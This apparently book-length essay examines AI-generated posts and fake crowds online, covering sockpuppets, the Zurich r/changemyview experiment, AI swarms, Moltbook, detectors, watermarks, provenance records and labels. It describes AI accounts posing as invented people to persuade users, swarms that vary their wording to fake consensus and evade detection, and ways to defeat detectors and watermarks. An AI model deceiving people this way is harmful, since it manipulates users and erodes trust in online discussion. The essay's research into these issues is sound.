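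AI can also help some newcomers get noticed. In the experiments Fourie describes, access to ChatGPT made evaluators more accurate about applicants from non-English-speaking countries, because poor English had been hiding good candidates. A nurse in Manila who writes awkward English could benefit in the same way, but only if readers still judge her by her post's content rather than her follower count.

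## What do likes, replies and votes mean when accounts may not be people?

Readers who can no longer judge the nurse by her prose may look at her follower count or the likes on her post. These numbers are useful only if different people are behind them. If so, four hundred likes are evidence that about four hundred people saw the post and thought well enough of it to press a button, and many grateful replies suggest that many parents found the advice useful.

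### One operator with many accounts

Suppose members of a town's online forum are discussing whether to close a bridge to cars. A hundred residents reply, 30 in favour and 70 against. One of the 30 also runs 60 other accounts and posts a different reply from each.

| | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who replied | 30 | 70 |
| Replies on the page | 90 | 70 |

All 60 extra replies are accurate, polite and well written, and the operator believes every word. A moderator who read them one by one would find nothing to remove. But people who scroll through the discussion will think most residents who care about the bridge want it closed, and a councillor may vote accordingly. That conclusion would have been right if 60 other residents had posted the same replies.

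So two pages can be word-for-word identical, and only one of them misleads its readers. The same-harm argument can't account for this, because its third step attributes the harm to what a post contains and how far it spreads. The example shows that something not on the page can do harm. But the operator could have typed the 60 replies by hand, so the example doesn't yet show that AI has changed anything.

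Counts can also be evidence about facts. Suppose a good bicycle shop satisfies 80% of its customers and a bad one satisfies 40%. If a randomly chosen customer is satisfied, the odds that the shop is good double. If five randomly chosen customers are all satisfied, the odds are multiplied by 2⁵ = 32. But if one satisfied customer posts five reviews from five accounts, the odds should only double, even though all five reviews are true.

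Real counts were never as informative as that, because people copy one another and respond most to whatever the feed puts first. If any two people's ratings have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* ratings is about as informative as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between ratings is 0.1, a hundred ratings carry about as much information as nine independent ones. When one operator gives all hundred, the correlation is 1 and they carry only as much information as a single rating. Ratings from people who influence each other are therefore still better evidence than the same number from one operator's accounts.

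Ranking software makes the same mistake as the councillor. Under the invented rule from earlier, where a like earns one point and a comment five, 30 accounts that each like and comment once add 180 points, which is more than the baiting post's total score of 165.

### Sockpuppets, bought likes and hired commenters

People faked crowds long before language models. A sockpuppet is an extra account that someone uses to pose as another person, such as an author praising his own novel. Firms sell likes and followers in bulk, and governments and companies have hired people to comment while posing as ordinary members of the public. These methods all had limits. One person could keep up only so many sockpuppets, bought likes raised a count but didn't produce replies, and hired commenters had to be paid.

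*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the Russian Internet Research Agency's large 2016 operation on Twitter. Just 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and the research detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues don't call the operation a complete failure, since it also aimed to spread distrust, but they think its reliance on human staff made it slow and expensive.

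Operators still inflate view counts with bots, an old method that doesn't require generative AI. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators did this before the US midterm elections. Some of the videos were AI-generated clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats.

### What language models change

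Language models make much more difference to replies than to likes or views, which contain no text. An operator who wanted 60 different replies used to have to write them or pay someone else to. To save effort, many posted the same text from several accounts, which exposed them. As Schroeder and colleagues explain, detection generally depends on finding accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent.

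A model can word each reply differently, keep an account's supposed job and opinions consistent for months, and answer questions. In TsviBT's example about Alice, David could ask Carol and Bob whether they had both relied on Eve. If software ran both accounts, each could give him a different, plausible answer.

Facebook's 2018 formula gave a substantial comment 30 times the weight of a like. That is reasonable if comments take people more effort, but with a language model, writing one takes little more effort than a like.

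### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

The best-known test of such accounts took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich answered posts there with AI-generated comments, without telling anyone. A researcher checked each comment before it went up.

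Their interim write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three randomly assigned versions. In one, the models saw only the post. In another, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by a model from the person's earlier posts. The third used a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
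|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI with the post only | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on past winners | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

These figures probably overstate the AI's success. The researchers answered 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because users later deleted the rest. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of about 7.7%. That is still nearly three times the human rate, though the two figures don't count comments in quite the same way. A delta records only what someone said at the time, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted. Using personal details made almost no difference to the AI's success.

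The accounts also posed as people with invented lives, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that moderators later released. Of these, 42.9% claimed an identity and 64.7% appealed to personal experience, but only 3.9% cited formal credentials. Nobody can tell whether the invented lives won more deltas, because the archive doesn't show which version produced each comment and the researchers never compared honest accounts with dishonest ones.

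The researchers reported that no user said they suspected AI had written the comments. Reddit did better, removing 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, although the order of events is unclear.

The accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. Real users presumably gave most of them, so the experiment shows that a made-up person can earn real approval. The released comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, and two of the accounts rarely appeared in the same one. The experiment therefore didn't test the effect of several made-up people acting in the same discussion.

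### How moderators, Reddit and the university reacted

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study in March 2025, after finishing it, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators replied that they often help researchers who ask first but couldn't accept anyone manipulating members, and they complained to the university.

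The university had given the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the project produced important insights and carried minimal risks. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands.

The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish, according to *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Its ethics committee had advised them beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. The committee planned stricter reviews. 404 Media also found that the researchers had falsely told the profiling model that the Reddit users had given informed consent. Research Live's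 *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers later apologised again and permanently stopped using the data.

Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Commenters on Retraction Watch disagreed about this too. One made a version of the same-harm argument, saying that the effect came from the words and that everyone on the forum was pseudonymous anyway. Another replied that they were willing to change their mind online only because they believed they were talking to a person.

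Software can contribute to a discussion without being passed off as a person. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found that a bot broadened the range of arguments even when they disclosed that it was AI.

### Could AI swarms fake a majority?

In January 2026, Schroeder and 21 co-authors warned in the journal *Science* about fake crowds. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

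Their main worry is false consensus. Averaging many people's judgements can give a better answer than asking an expert, but only if the judgements are independent. People also base their opinions partly on what others seem to think. A swarm could therefore make a fringe view look popular in several communities at once, and real people might then adopt and repeat it. In *AI swarms could fake public consensus*, from City St George's, co-author Andrea Baronchelli describes this as a shift from persuading people to manipulating what they perceive as normal.

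Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and most likely where platforms reward coordinated posting. They also note that people may move to smaller communities or rely more on established news outlets.

Sceptics have good evidence that mass persuasion is difficult. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, which came out before the *Science* article, cites a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. In laboratory studies, repetition makes claims more believable, but the effect disappears when people don't trust the source. These findings are a serious problem for anyone who expects a swarm to swing an election. They are a weaker answer to Baronchelli, because campaign advertisements come from an obviously interested party, while a fake crowd looks like one's neighbours.

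A more direct reply is pixelraider's blog post *AI swarms and the myth of the online public square*, which argues that social media never reflected majority opinion, since a small and unrepresentative minority writes most of the political posts, and that polls measure opinion far better. That is a good reason not to treat replies as a poll, but politicians and journalists sometimes do. Many counts also have nothing to do with national opinion and cover things nobody runs polls on, such as whether a kettle's handle falls off.

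Some new evidence suggests that a campaign can succeed without changing anyone's mind. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University discuss their study of a Russian campaign. They followed 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. For each story, they counted the posts on X that contained both his name and a keyword, often one that people hadn't previously used in connection with him, such as "Cartier". In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy on average. Linvill argues that this can influence politicians who take such talk as a sign of what the public believes.

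The 8% measures attention, and a post debunking the Cartier story would presumably count towards it. The campaign also relied on influencers and on real people who repeated the stories, so it isn't an example of a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) notes that the components of swarms are emerging, but that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. Bond (2026) reports in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that researchers saw Kremlin-backed groups returning to tactics from earlier elections before the US midterms. Swarms could plausibly mislead people, but there is no measured case of one shifting public opinion.

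### People posing as software on Moltbook

Moltbook had the opposite problem, because people could post there while posing as AI agents. The forum opened in January 2026 for agents only, and people were only supposed to watch. Within days, agents appeared to be founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them, or roughly one for every 88 agents.

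Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out which agents were acting on their own. Most ran on software that activated them on a regular schedule, every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggested that a person had stepped in. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.18, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores about 1.3, although both average four hours.

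Li classed 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous because they scored below 0.5. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which suggested human influence, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts had written 32% of all comments, and their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened.

A 44-hour shutdown let Li check the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports the method, but an attentive owner might reconnect an agent quickly without telling it what to post. Unreliable hosting could also make an autonomous agent post irregularly. The method would be less useful on an ordinary network, where operators want their accounts to look human and have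 no reason to post on a schedule.

### Digg closed and Reddit began checking for people

Digg, a site where users vote links up or down, relaunched in early 2026 and closed its open beta in March. Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'* reports that spammers arrived within hours of the launch. The company used its own tools and outside ones, and banned thousands of accounts (tens of thousands, according to Chowdhry's *Digg*), but couldn't keep up. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said that a community platform has lost its foundation when nobody can trust that the votes and comments are real.

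Bots may not have been the only reason. Reuters reports that Digg also blamed its failure to find a place among established competitors, and a company in that position might prefer to emphasise an outside attack. Still, votes determine what people see on a site like Digg, so bots can easily overwhelm a new site with few real voters. The company kept a small team to rebuild Digg.

Reddit, which is much larger, stayed open and changed its rules. On 25 March 2026, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that Reddit would label permitted automated accounts, keep removing spam, and check that some accounts had a person behind them, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks apply only in "rare" cases where an account's behaviour looks automated, and that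 Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Huffman as saying the aim was to confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". He later acknowledged that bots had become harder to tell from people as AI improved, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026).

Reddit is less strict about AI-generated text. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that Reddit lets each community set its own standards. This makes sense if the main goal is to keep vote counts accurate. A person who posts AI-generated text still has one vote, but an operator with 60 accounts has 60 votes, even if a human wrote every post.

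X makes a similar distinction in Community Notes, its system for adding corrections to posts. X allows AI systems to write notes, and DiResta (2026) describes building one in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. A note appears only after enough raters with different perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate. Readers can check a note's claims and sources whoever wrote it, but they have to trust that the raters are separate people.

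## Can authorship still be verified, and do labels help?

Reddit can check that a person is behind an account without checking who wrote its posts. Whether anyone will take responsibility for those posts is a separate question, and no single method answers all three questions. Text detectors look for statistical signs of machine writing. Watermarks are hidden marks that an AI company adds to its models' output. Signed provenance records are attached to a file and list the tools and edits used to make it. Proof of personhood checks that an account belongs to a distinct human being.

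| Method | Did a person write it? | Does a person vouch for it? | Which person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector | Gives an estimate | No | No |
| Watermark | A mark points to a certain model, but a missing mark shows nothing | No | No |
| Signed provenance record | Lists the tools that somebody recorded | Shows who signed the record | Can name the signer |
| Proof of personhood | No | Shows only that somebody could | Need not say |

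A manager who pastes a model's draft into a post would pass a personhood check, and a detector might flag the same post as AI-generated. Both results would be correct, but neither would show whether the manager had read the draft.

### How accurate are text detectors?

A detector gives each text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Pangram gets its score from a neural network trained on human and AI writing. GPTZero relies on how surprising the word choices are and how much that varies through the text. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text.

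The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages predated ChatGPT and came from 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three leading AI models wrote the other passages, either from a prompt of a few words or by imitating the style of one of the writers after reading five of that writer's passages.

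| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, plain prompt | AI passages missed, imitated style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human-written texts would still make no errors on a sample of 495 about one time in 20, so a score of 0 out of 495 doesn't show that a detector never makes this mistake. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. Pangram wrongly flagged one of them, or 0.02%.

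Pangram did much worse at catching AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce abstracts to their key points, then write new abstracts from those points. Pangram classified 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to test how well they work on new models. Detectors trained on a company's earlier models usually caught about 95% of a new model's rewrites. But they caught only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. A detector's accuracy can therefore fall sharply when a new model is released, and any published figure applies only to the versions tested. At the end of September 2026, Pangram retired the version used in both of these studies.

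Running more detectors doesn't solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno set each of 23 detectors to flag 1% of human abstracts. When they combined the results, counting any abstract flagged by at least one detector, they caught nearly all the AI rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged fewer than 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

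Readers who test several passages are also more likely to get a false flag. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human passages, someone who tests ten has almost a 10% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) says a reader accused him of using AI after Pangram flagged a section of about 300 words as 100% AI-written. Pangram classed the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as 100% human. deBoer says that no model wrote or edited any of it.

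Short posts are harder to judge than essays. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of posts about disasters, warns that the statistical cues detectors use may be weak or even reversed in short messages. It also cites research in which training a model on people's social media posts made its output much harder to detect. The onion post has 26 words, about half the minimum length in Pangram's study of social networks.

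Still, the best detectors are much better than people. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. Given one AI-generated essay and one human essay, admissions staff would find the AI-generated one more suspicious about 70% of the time. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three years before ChatGPT.

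Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research in which detectors flagged writing by non-native English speakers more often, but Isley and colleagues found no sign of this with GPTZero. That is reassuring, but only about one detector and one kind of essay. Other detectors can be useless. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that some detectors got every human text wrong.

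### Why an accurate detector can still accuse many people wrongly

The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common AI-generated posts are. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 95% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 posts on two networks. The network with 14% AI posts is close to Pangram's overall figure for social media, and the one with 3% is like Reddit's shorter posts.

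| | 14% AI-generated | 3% AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI posts | 1,400 | 300 |
| AI posts flagged | 1,330 | 285 |
| Human posts flagged | 86 | 97 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 6% | 25% |

In general, if *s* is the share of posts that are AI-generated, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *w* the share of human posts it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are wrong = w(1 − s) / (w(1 − s) + c × s)

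So a moderator who used the same software on both networks and punished every flagged writer would be wrong about one in 17 on the first and one in four on the second. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.02% of human posts, as Pangram did with the abstracts, fewer than 1% of its flags would be wrong even on the second network.

Missed AI posts also matter, because readers may assume that a person wrote any unflagged post. Suppose the detector caught only 20% of AI posts, roughly Pangram's result for Muse-Glimmer. On the first network, about 12% of the unflagged posts would then be AI-generated, compared with 14% of all posts, so readers could infer almost nothing from the absence of a flag.

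### Watermarks

A watermark avoids some of this guesswork because the AI company deliberately adds the evidence. One method for text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half at each word and labels one half "green". The model then picks green words slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green words.

A person who doesn't know the key will use green words about half the time, so a 200-word post will have about 100. Fewer than one human post in 100 million would have 140 or more, so that many is strong evidence of a watermark. A 50-word post with the same proportion, 35 green words, is much weaker evidence, because about one human post in 300 would have that many by chance. Rewording a post also weakens the evidence, because it replaces green words with random ones. So watermarks, like detectors, work worst on short posts and on posts that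 somebody has tried to disguise.

An image model can embed a hidden signal in the pixels, as with Google's SynthID. *Unspectacular Feed* notes that manipulating an image can make such marks harder to detect, and people who want to deceive can still choose a model that adds none.

A watermark can be strong evidence that a particular model produced something, but it gives no information about the person who posted it. The chemotherapy patient who asked a model to fix her grammar might have the same watermark in her post as a spammer faking an illness.

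### Signed provenance records

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A camera or editing program that supports the standard attaches a record to the file and signs it cryptographically, so anyone can check for later changes. The record can include the author, the tool and the editing history. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard is meant to prove that content is authentic as well as to disclose the use of AI.

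The record is easy to lose, though. A screenshot doesn't preserve it, and a platform that doesn't support the standard may strip it out. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded content with standard provenance signals. Only 61% of these uploads received an AI label, and the platforms commonly removed the signals afterwards. Only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in sensitive subject areas had a label from the platform.

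A valid signature also doesn't prove that a post is true. Someone could post a genuine, signed photograph of a 2019 flood as a picture of yesterday's storm. If the signed record includes the date, a careful reader might catch this, but it doesn't show whether the caption is true. A signature on an article can show who published it, but not whether they wrote it or copied it from a chatbot.

Signed records are more useful for earning trust than for catching deceivers. A hospital could sign a nurse's video about children's fevers, and viewers who trust the hospital would have a reason to trust her. In Spence's terms, this works as a signal as long as an impostor can't easily get the hospital's signature. But viewers would be wrong to treat every unsigned video as suspect, since most honest people have no institution to sign for them.

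### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood mainly addresses fake crowds. In one version, a person shows an identity document or has a body scan, and an issuer gives them a digital credential. In another, existing members vouch for newcomers. Either way, a social network can accept each credential only once, and cryptography can let the network confirm that a credential is valid and unused without learning whose it is.

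In the bridge dispute, this would have limited the operator to one account and one reply, so the page would have shown 30 replies in favour instead of 90. A weaker check would confirm that somebody is present but not that they are a different person each time, so the operator could pass it 61 times. Even with unique credentials, an operator might pay 60 residents to lend theirs, so the method makes a fake crowd more expensive but can't rule one out.

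It wouldn't stop any of the 100 residents from pasting in AI text, and it wouldn't stop liars, since the man who typed the onion post would pass. A network would also have to decide what to do about people without documents, people who don't want a scan, and people who have a good reason to keep two accounts, such as a teacher who posts about her health under another name.

### What happened when the EA Forum asked writers to disclose AI

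The simplest way to find out who wrote a post is to ask. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, had a rule asking users to disclose AI use, but replaced it on 3 July 2026, giving two reasons (EA Forum, 2026). Some users who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added unnecessary disclosures. Others posted low-effort AI text under a notice claiming they had substantially edited and endorsed it.

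The forum now runs Pangram on posts and labels them automatically. A post gets either no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and they set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text go unlabeled. Writers can see their label while drafting and can dispute it with the moderators. Showing the label early is fair to people whose own writing looks like AI, but it also lets people who want to hide their AI use revise a post until the label disappears.

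According to the announcement, Pangram had been "remarkably accurate" when moderators used it to settle disputes under the old rule. Their experience is useful, but it doesn't measure Pangram's accuracy, because moderators usually can't find out for certain who wrote a post.

The forum rejected a ban because some writers find AI very helpful and some readers don't mind it. It also rejected leaving everything to votes, because readers can spend time on a post that looks worth reading before finding that it contains only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. The new labels address this familiar complaint about effort and vouching only indirectly. They show an estimate of how much of the wording came from a model, whereas the old notices were at least meant to show whether the author stood behind it.

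Users disagreed about whether AI wording was the right thing to label. One wanted to know when they were talking to a person "without an AI in between", however good the ideas were. Another objected that someone could follow a model's faulty research and write it up in their own words, while a careful writer might check everything and have a model write the draft. The automatic label would flag only the careful writer. A label on wording helps readers who want human conversation but can mislead those who want reliable research.

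### Do labels make readers more accurate?

Most experiments find that labels don't help readers judge what to believe. To do that, labels would have to lower belief in false posts without lowering it in true ones.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested an AI label on 3,861 people in Britain in mid-2024. The participants came from a random sample of addresses, so the results are more representative than those of most studies in this area. Everyone read an article about universal basic income styled like a BBC page, and half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it.

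The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced readers' interest in the policy, but didn't change their support for it or increase their general worry about misinformation. The lack of change in support fits the finding by Gallegos and colleagues that labels hardly affect persuasion.

Telling people about generative AI before they read the article reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy. Many people in Britain knew little about AI at the time, so the effect might be smaller now that they know more.

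Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. To separate the image's origin from the claim's truth, they included every combination of true or false claims and AI-generated or human-made images. A control group saw no labels. The other participants saw labels on AI images, but for some of them, a third of the posts were labeled incorrectly.

| Claim | Image | Effect of labels on correct answers |
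|---|---|---|
| False | AI-generated | More |
| True | AI-generated | Fewer |
| False | Human-made | Fewer |
| True | Human-made | No clear change |

People seem to have treated the label as a sign of whether the claim was true. This helped them slightly with false claims that had AI images, which they judged correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But they also doubted more true claims that had AI images and believed more false claims that had human-made ones.

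Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They averaged 0.41 on a standard measure of this ability, compared with 0.47 in the control group. Someone who believed half of the false claims would believe about 66% of the true ones at a score of 0.41 and 68% at 0.47. The loss is small, but it is a poor result for a policy meant to protect people from misinformation.

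The same thing may happen with text. *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), a press release about a study in the science communication journal JCOM, reports that labels made true scientific information seem less credible and false claims seem more credible.

An "AI-generated" label gives accurate information about a picture's origin, and people who want human art can act on it. Problems arise when platforms or lawmakers treat the label as a fact-check, because it doesn't show whether what the picture depicts is true.

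### Do unlabeled posts look more authentic?

Since no method catches every AI image, a feed will contain labeled AI images, unlabeled ones and photographs. Researchers worry about an "implied authenticity effect", in which people take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested labels on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person judged whether the events in twelve posts had really happened. Six of the images were AI-generated or altered, and two of the three groups saw labels on three of those six. The label "AI-generated" lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.27 standard deviations, and "Misleading" lowered it by 0.28. Seeing labels also raised the perceived authenticity of unlabeled images by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much.

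That increase was clear only for genuine photographs. For unlabeled AI images it was about half as large and not statistically significant. So the study supports the general effect but doesn't show that unlabeled fakes become more convincing. The effect may even be a benefit, if labels help people trust real photographs again. The researchers say they had too few participants to settle this.

Other experiments differ on the size of the effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic. Labels also reduced belief in posts whose claims were true. *It Works When It Works* reports almost no overall effect on unlabeled AI images. Seeing labels made people assume that unlabeled images were human-made, but it also made them more suspicious of images in general,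 and the two reactions apparently cancelled out. Labels in that study also did not change whether people thought a post was true.

The balance between those two reactions could easily shift. People have good reason to trust unlabeled images if a network labels nearly all AI images, but not if it labels a third of them, as in the deepfake audit. Most users have no way of knowing what share their network labels.

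### Why creators hide AI use

Creators have reasons to avoid labels. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an Instagram creator who used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout. The creator hadn't disclosed this and feared that viewers would scroll past a labeled post, assuming that AI had made all of it. The same study cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether or not the disclosure was voluntary.

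By contrast, Joos and colleagues found no penalty for AI-revised LinkedIn posts when nobody mentioned AI. Someone who uses AI without saying so therefore often does better than someone who admits it. The master's applicants faced a similar choice when they had to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI. In 2025, 56% of them still submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written.

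A more detailed disclosure might reduce the penalty by distinguishing a small edit from a fully generated picture. *Unspectacular Feed* tested a system in which creators marked the altered parts of an image and explained why they had used AI. Creators found it helped them explain their work, but viewers who approved of a disclosure didn't always trust the picture. The study had 15 people in each group, enough to show that the idea is workable but too few to measure how much it would change behaviour.

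### When is a disclosure rule worth having?

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built an economic model of this choice. A creator can make a post by hand or with AI. A handmade post is worth 1 and costs *c* to make, while an AI post is worth *v* and costs a fraction of *c*. The platform keeps a share of the revenue, and its detector is right with probability *β*.

Viewers value a post less if they know AI made it, and how much less depends on the creator's field. Without a disclosure rule, viewers find out only if a detector catches the post. With a rule, creators can disclose that they used AI and accept the lower value, or hide it and risk being caught. Those who are caught lose some of their viewers' trust and face a penalty.

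In the example below, the platform keeps 30% of revenue, the detector is right 60% of the time, a handmade post costs 0.5 and an AI post costs 0.25. Both kinds of post are worth 1 before any loss from labeling. A labeled AI post keeps 60% of its value for viewers in one creator's field and 80% for viewers in the other's. If a creator is caught hiding AI use, the remaining value falls by another fifth. If there is also a penalty, it takes 0.5 from the post's revenue before the platform takes its share.

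| Creator's choice | Viewers keep 60% of value | Viewers keep 80% of value |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with no disclosure rule | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Handmade | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AI, disclosed | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| AI, hidden, no penalty | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| AI, hidden, penalty of 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The second creator, for example, earns 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.31 from the disclosed post. With no disclosure rule, both creators use AI. With a rule but no penalty, the first creator hides the use of AI. With the penalty, the first goes back to making posts by hand and the second discloses the use of AI.

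The platform's income from the two posts, excluding penalties, rises from about 0.49 without a disclosure rule to 0.54 with an enforced one, because viewers then value the handmade post more. But the creators' combined profit falls from about 0.65 to 0.51. Wu, Zhang and Mehra prove that in their model a disclosure rule always reduces total creator profit, even when it benefits the platform.

They conclude that the platform gains from a rule only when AI posts are moderately valuable and moderately cheaper to make. If AI posts are poor, the rule mostly discourages people from using AI and brings little in return. If AI posts are very good, labels and penalties make viewers undervalue them. As AI improves, the platform's best penalty goes from strict to partial and eventually to none.

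This is a useful warning that a rule that makes sense now may not later, but "worth having" here means good for the platform's profit. The model gives no separate value to a reader's wish to know who wrote a post. Each creator also makes exactly one post, so the model leaves out creators who flood a platform with posts. It also assumes that wrongly flagged creators can appeal successfully at no cost, an assumption deBoer might dispute, since he bought a Pangram licence to defend an essay he says he wrote himself.

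## Do platforms' rules target AI origin, low quality or deception?

Platforms can do more about AI-generated content than require disclosure, and the rules they choose are a rough test of whether the problem is new. If it is old, rules on quality and ranking that ignore the tool should be enough, but if the problem is that nobody can tell who wrote a post, the rules should address the post's origin or require people to disclose it.

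It's only a rough test because companies also choose rules to save money, avoid bad publicity and protect their own AI products. The table sorts the main rules by what triggers them.

| Platform | What the rule covers | Consequence | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Repetitive, mass-produced videos | No payment | Low quality |
| LinkedIn | Generic, low-value posts | Less reach | Low quality |
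| Snapchat | Wholly AI-generated videos | No recommendation in Spotlight | AI origin |
| Pinterest | AI-generated images | Fewer of them for users who ask | AI origin |
| TikTok | Realistic AI media | Creators must label it | Deception |
| Facebook and Instagram | Realistic AI media without a label | No recommendation | Deception |

### Most platforms started with the rules they had

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collected the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. It found explicit rules on AI-generated content at 27 platforms, and 25 of those extended existing rules, such as bans on impersonation, hate speech and scams, to cover it. Meta, for example, said that its standards apply to all content, including AI-generated content.

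Fisher and colleagues recommended this, and it fits the same-harm argument well. But these rules cover posts that would be forbidden anyway, and most slop isn't forbidden.

Another common approach was disclosure. Eighteen platforms had rules on disclosing or labeling AI-generated content, but what they expected of users varied a lot.

| What users had to do | Platforms |
|---|---|
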